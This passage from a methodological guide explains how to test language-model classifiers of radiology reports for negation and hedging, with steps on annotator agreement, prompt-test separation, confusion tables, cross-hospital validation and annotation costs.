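Their experiment used images, and reports need one more distinction. A radiologist may be unsure about a patient even when every reader agrees that the report expresses doubt. Readers might all label "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" as hedged, but they are more likely to disagree about "Minimal if any effusion". Grouping findings by reader agreement separates clear hedges, which a good classifier should recognise, from wordings that readers label inconsistently.

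With two annotators, testers can only split findings into agreed and disputed. That split is still useful for scoring a classifier, but they would need a third person for a fair comparison with human readers. Elangovan and colleagues had about 201,000 breast screening examinations, most with only two readings. They used one of the two doctors' labels in place of another doctor's, so the human score was a perfect 1.00 wherever the two agreed.

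### Step 6: keep prompt writing apart from the test set

Whoever writes the prompt should develop it on a separate set of perhaps 80 to 100 reports from different patients. Li and colleagues did not do this for the rules they added to Claude's prompt.

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that test data can also leak through the prompt. Someone who has read the test reports may write a prompt that suits them, even if no report appears in both sets. They recommend that researchers disclose whether the prompt writers had seen the test data. In a study they cite, asking a model to "calculate" rather than "determine" a category for liver lesions gave substantially different results.

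Testers should use the same model version throughout, along with the same prompt. A chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of several versions, and its provider can switch between them without notice. A hospital should therefore rerun its test set whenever the model or prompt changes. It should also keep the test set private, so that future models are less likely to have seen the reports in training.

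### Step 7: publish the whole confusion table

The table should have a row for each reference status and a column for each label, plus a column for answers that the software could not read. The extra column keeps unreadable answers in the results. In Kikuchi's study, the software could not read the output of five language models for between 19 and 260 of the 3,477 real sentences, and the researchers left those sentences out of the scores. At the institution where this happened most, every report that failed contained image references such as "[#1]", so whether the software can read an answer can depend on how a hospital writes its reports.

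Testers should publish one table for the separate groups and another for the ordinary sample, each giving precision, recall, confidence intervals and the number of cases for each status, so that other researchers can merge the statuses differently and recalculate the scores.

MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist by Park and colleagues, covers how researchers used the language model. Its eight categories are the model's identity, how the researchers accessed it, the type of input, any adaptation, how they developed the prompt, how they submitted it, how they handled random variation between answers, and whether the test data were independent. It has no item on negation, hedging or the mix of cases, so a study that tested only positive reports could satisfy every item.

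This is more a gap in coverage than a flaw, because Park and colleagues limited the checklist to matters specific to language models and refer researchers to broader guidelines for the rest. A team that tests a report classifier should add four items to the checklist: its rule for handling hedged findings, the number of cases in each status, the agreement between annotators and the full confusion table.

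Many studies don't report basic details of how they tested their models. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 41.1% the full prompt and 22.8% the number of times the researchers ran each query. The share with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after another checklist came out in July 2024. The review covers only the five months after that date, which is too short a time for a checklist to have had much effect.

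### Step 8: test at another hospital

A classifier that works at one hospital may fail on another's phrasing, as the rule-based RadPert did on Cambridge reports that ruled out pneumothorax. The second hospital should label its own sample of ordinary reports using the same written rules.

Kikuchi's study shows what to look for in the results. Its models sorted sentences into background, positive findings, negative findings and continuations of an earlier sentence. Two radiologists agreed on the correct label for each sentence. The table gives precision and recall for the best model.

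| Type of sentence | Machine-written: precision | Machine-written: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive finding | 0.957 | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.721 |
| Negative finding | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.933 |
| Background | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 0.947 |
| Continuation | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.561 | 0.692 |

Precision on positive findings stayed the same, which Kikuchi takes as evidence that the models had learned the relevant language, but the higher share of positive findings in the real test explains much of that stability. Positive findings made up 20% of the machine-written test sentences and 43% of the real ones. By rough arithmetic, the model wrongly labelled about 1.0% of the other sentences positive in the machine-written test and about 2.7% in the real one. If positive findings had stayed at 20%, precision would have fallen to about 0.87.

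The model handled denials fairly well. It labeled only 9 of about 1,000 real negative sentences as positive, and 4 of those contained weak negation or a description of stability, such as "unclear" or "maintained reduction". Its recall was worse, as it missed 28% of the positive sentences. Kikuchi argues that missed sentences do little harm when the aim is to collect reliable training data for image models, but they would probably do more harm in a hospital that uses the model to send alerts.

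The drop reflects both the move from machine-written to real reports and differences between hospitals. Accuracy across the seven institutions ranged from 74% to 88%, which gives some idea of how much results could vary between hospitals. The scheme had no separate status for hedged findings, so the study can't show whether accuracy drops more for them than for negated findings.

### What it costs, and a version for a small team

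Most of the work is reading reports. The table gives possible numbers for one finding, assuming one minute per report, which is the low end of Shetty and colleagues' estimate for full annotation.

| | Full version | Small version |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 50 |
| Negated | 300 | 100 |
| Hedged | 100 | 50 |
| Unmentioned | 100 | From the ordinary sample |
| Ordinary sample | 500 | 100 |
| Sample from a second hospital | 300 | None |
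| Annotators | Two for every case | One, plus a second for all the hedges and 50 other cases |
| Reading time | About 47 hours | About 7 hours |

These figures exclude the time needed to search for cases and settle disagreements. Adding findings would increase the work less than proportionally, because annotators can mark several in one reading of the ordinary sample. A common compromise is to have a second annotator label only part of the set. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, the second annotator labelled 1,000 of the 6,000 reports.

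The small version is good at catching serious faults. A classifier that misreads 5% of denials, as System B did, would have less than a 1% chance of reading 100 denials without an error. System B also labelled the finding as present in 20 of 30 hedged reports, a fault that 50 hedged reports would easily reveal. But a classifier that misreads 1% of denials would have a 37% chance of making no errors on 100, so the small version isn't enough to approve a classifier for labelling rare findings in bulk.

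A team with two more hours should spend them reading every report the classifier flags in an unread batch of about 1,000. If the team has to cut further, the second hospital and the matched pairs can wait until someone else wants to use the classifier. The written rule for hedges takes about an hour, and the team can't score hedged reports without it.
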